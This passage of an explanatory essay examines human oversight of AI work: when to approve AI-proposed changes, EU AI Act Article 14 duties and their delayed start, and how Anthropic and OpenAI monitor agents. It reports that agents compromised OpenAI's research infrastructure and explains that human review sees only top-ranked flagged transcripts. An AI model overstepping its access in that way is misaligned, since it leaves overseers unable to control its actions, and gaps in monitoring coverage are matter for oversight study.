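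Refusing a correct change also gives up its gain. Suppose the AI proposes 100 changes and 95 are right. Refusing them all gives up 95 units of gain. It avoids 495 units of loss if the bank can't reverse the changes, but only 20 if it can. If the present software is losing payments and the right change would bring a gain of 10 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 99% to 91%, even without a way to reverse the change.

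Reviewers may give too little weight to the harm of refusing. Everyone at the bank will know who signed the change if the engineer approves one that makes customers pay twice, but customers whose payments keep getting lost are unlikely to blame her for refusing a good one. The health ministry with the 2,000-page vaccine plan has the same problem on a larger scale. If the plan is right, people will die because the ministry refused it, but nobody will be able to say which deaths it would have prevented.

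The rule is only as accurate as her estimate of *p*. If she can only place *p* between 90% and 99.5%, she can install a change that the bank can reverse, but she can't use the rule to decide whether to install an irreversible one. In that case, finding a way to reverse the change may be easier than finding better evidence.

### What European law asks of the overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

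- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The article is mostly about testing, refusing and reversing. It requires the overseer to understand the system's abilities and limits, but not the full reasons for each output. An overseer who knew that an AI was unreliable on unusual cases, and could overrule it there, might satisfy the article without following its arguments. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border work, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on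 it.

Providers must make all this possible, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether a particular overseer understands the system. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the law puts too much burden on providers and neglects other causes of automation bias, such as the work setting. The bank's engineer, for example, would still lack the 200 hours she needs to read the code, even if she were warned about automation bias.

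These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The listed fields include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An AI that decides who gets a loan would probably be covered, but one that writes payment software probably would not.

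### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI are already far from having people read everything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted as of May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude now checks proposed changes for faults before the company adopts them. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

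By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. Bodkin and colleagues quote the company's definition, under which Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". They point out that a person could do all three without understanding the work.

Other AI systems monitor most of what the agents do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and found that a monitor had blocked about one action in 47,000. A separate monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review only about the 50 highest-ranked transcripts, so what they see depends almost entirely on the ranking. If a serious case were ranked 500th, no person would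 read it unless another check brought it up.

People at OpenAI still intervene often in their agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 working days of work for every one done by a person. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. But someone can redirect an agent because a test failed, without reading its code, and OpenAI does not report how much of the agents' output people read. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at the company, as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore.

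OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. For example, in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. It didn't need to follow all of the agents' reasoning to do this, but it did need to know what they had done, which it learned only after the infrastructure was compromised.
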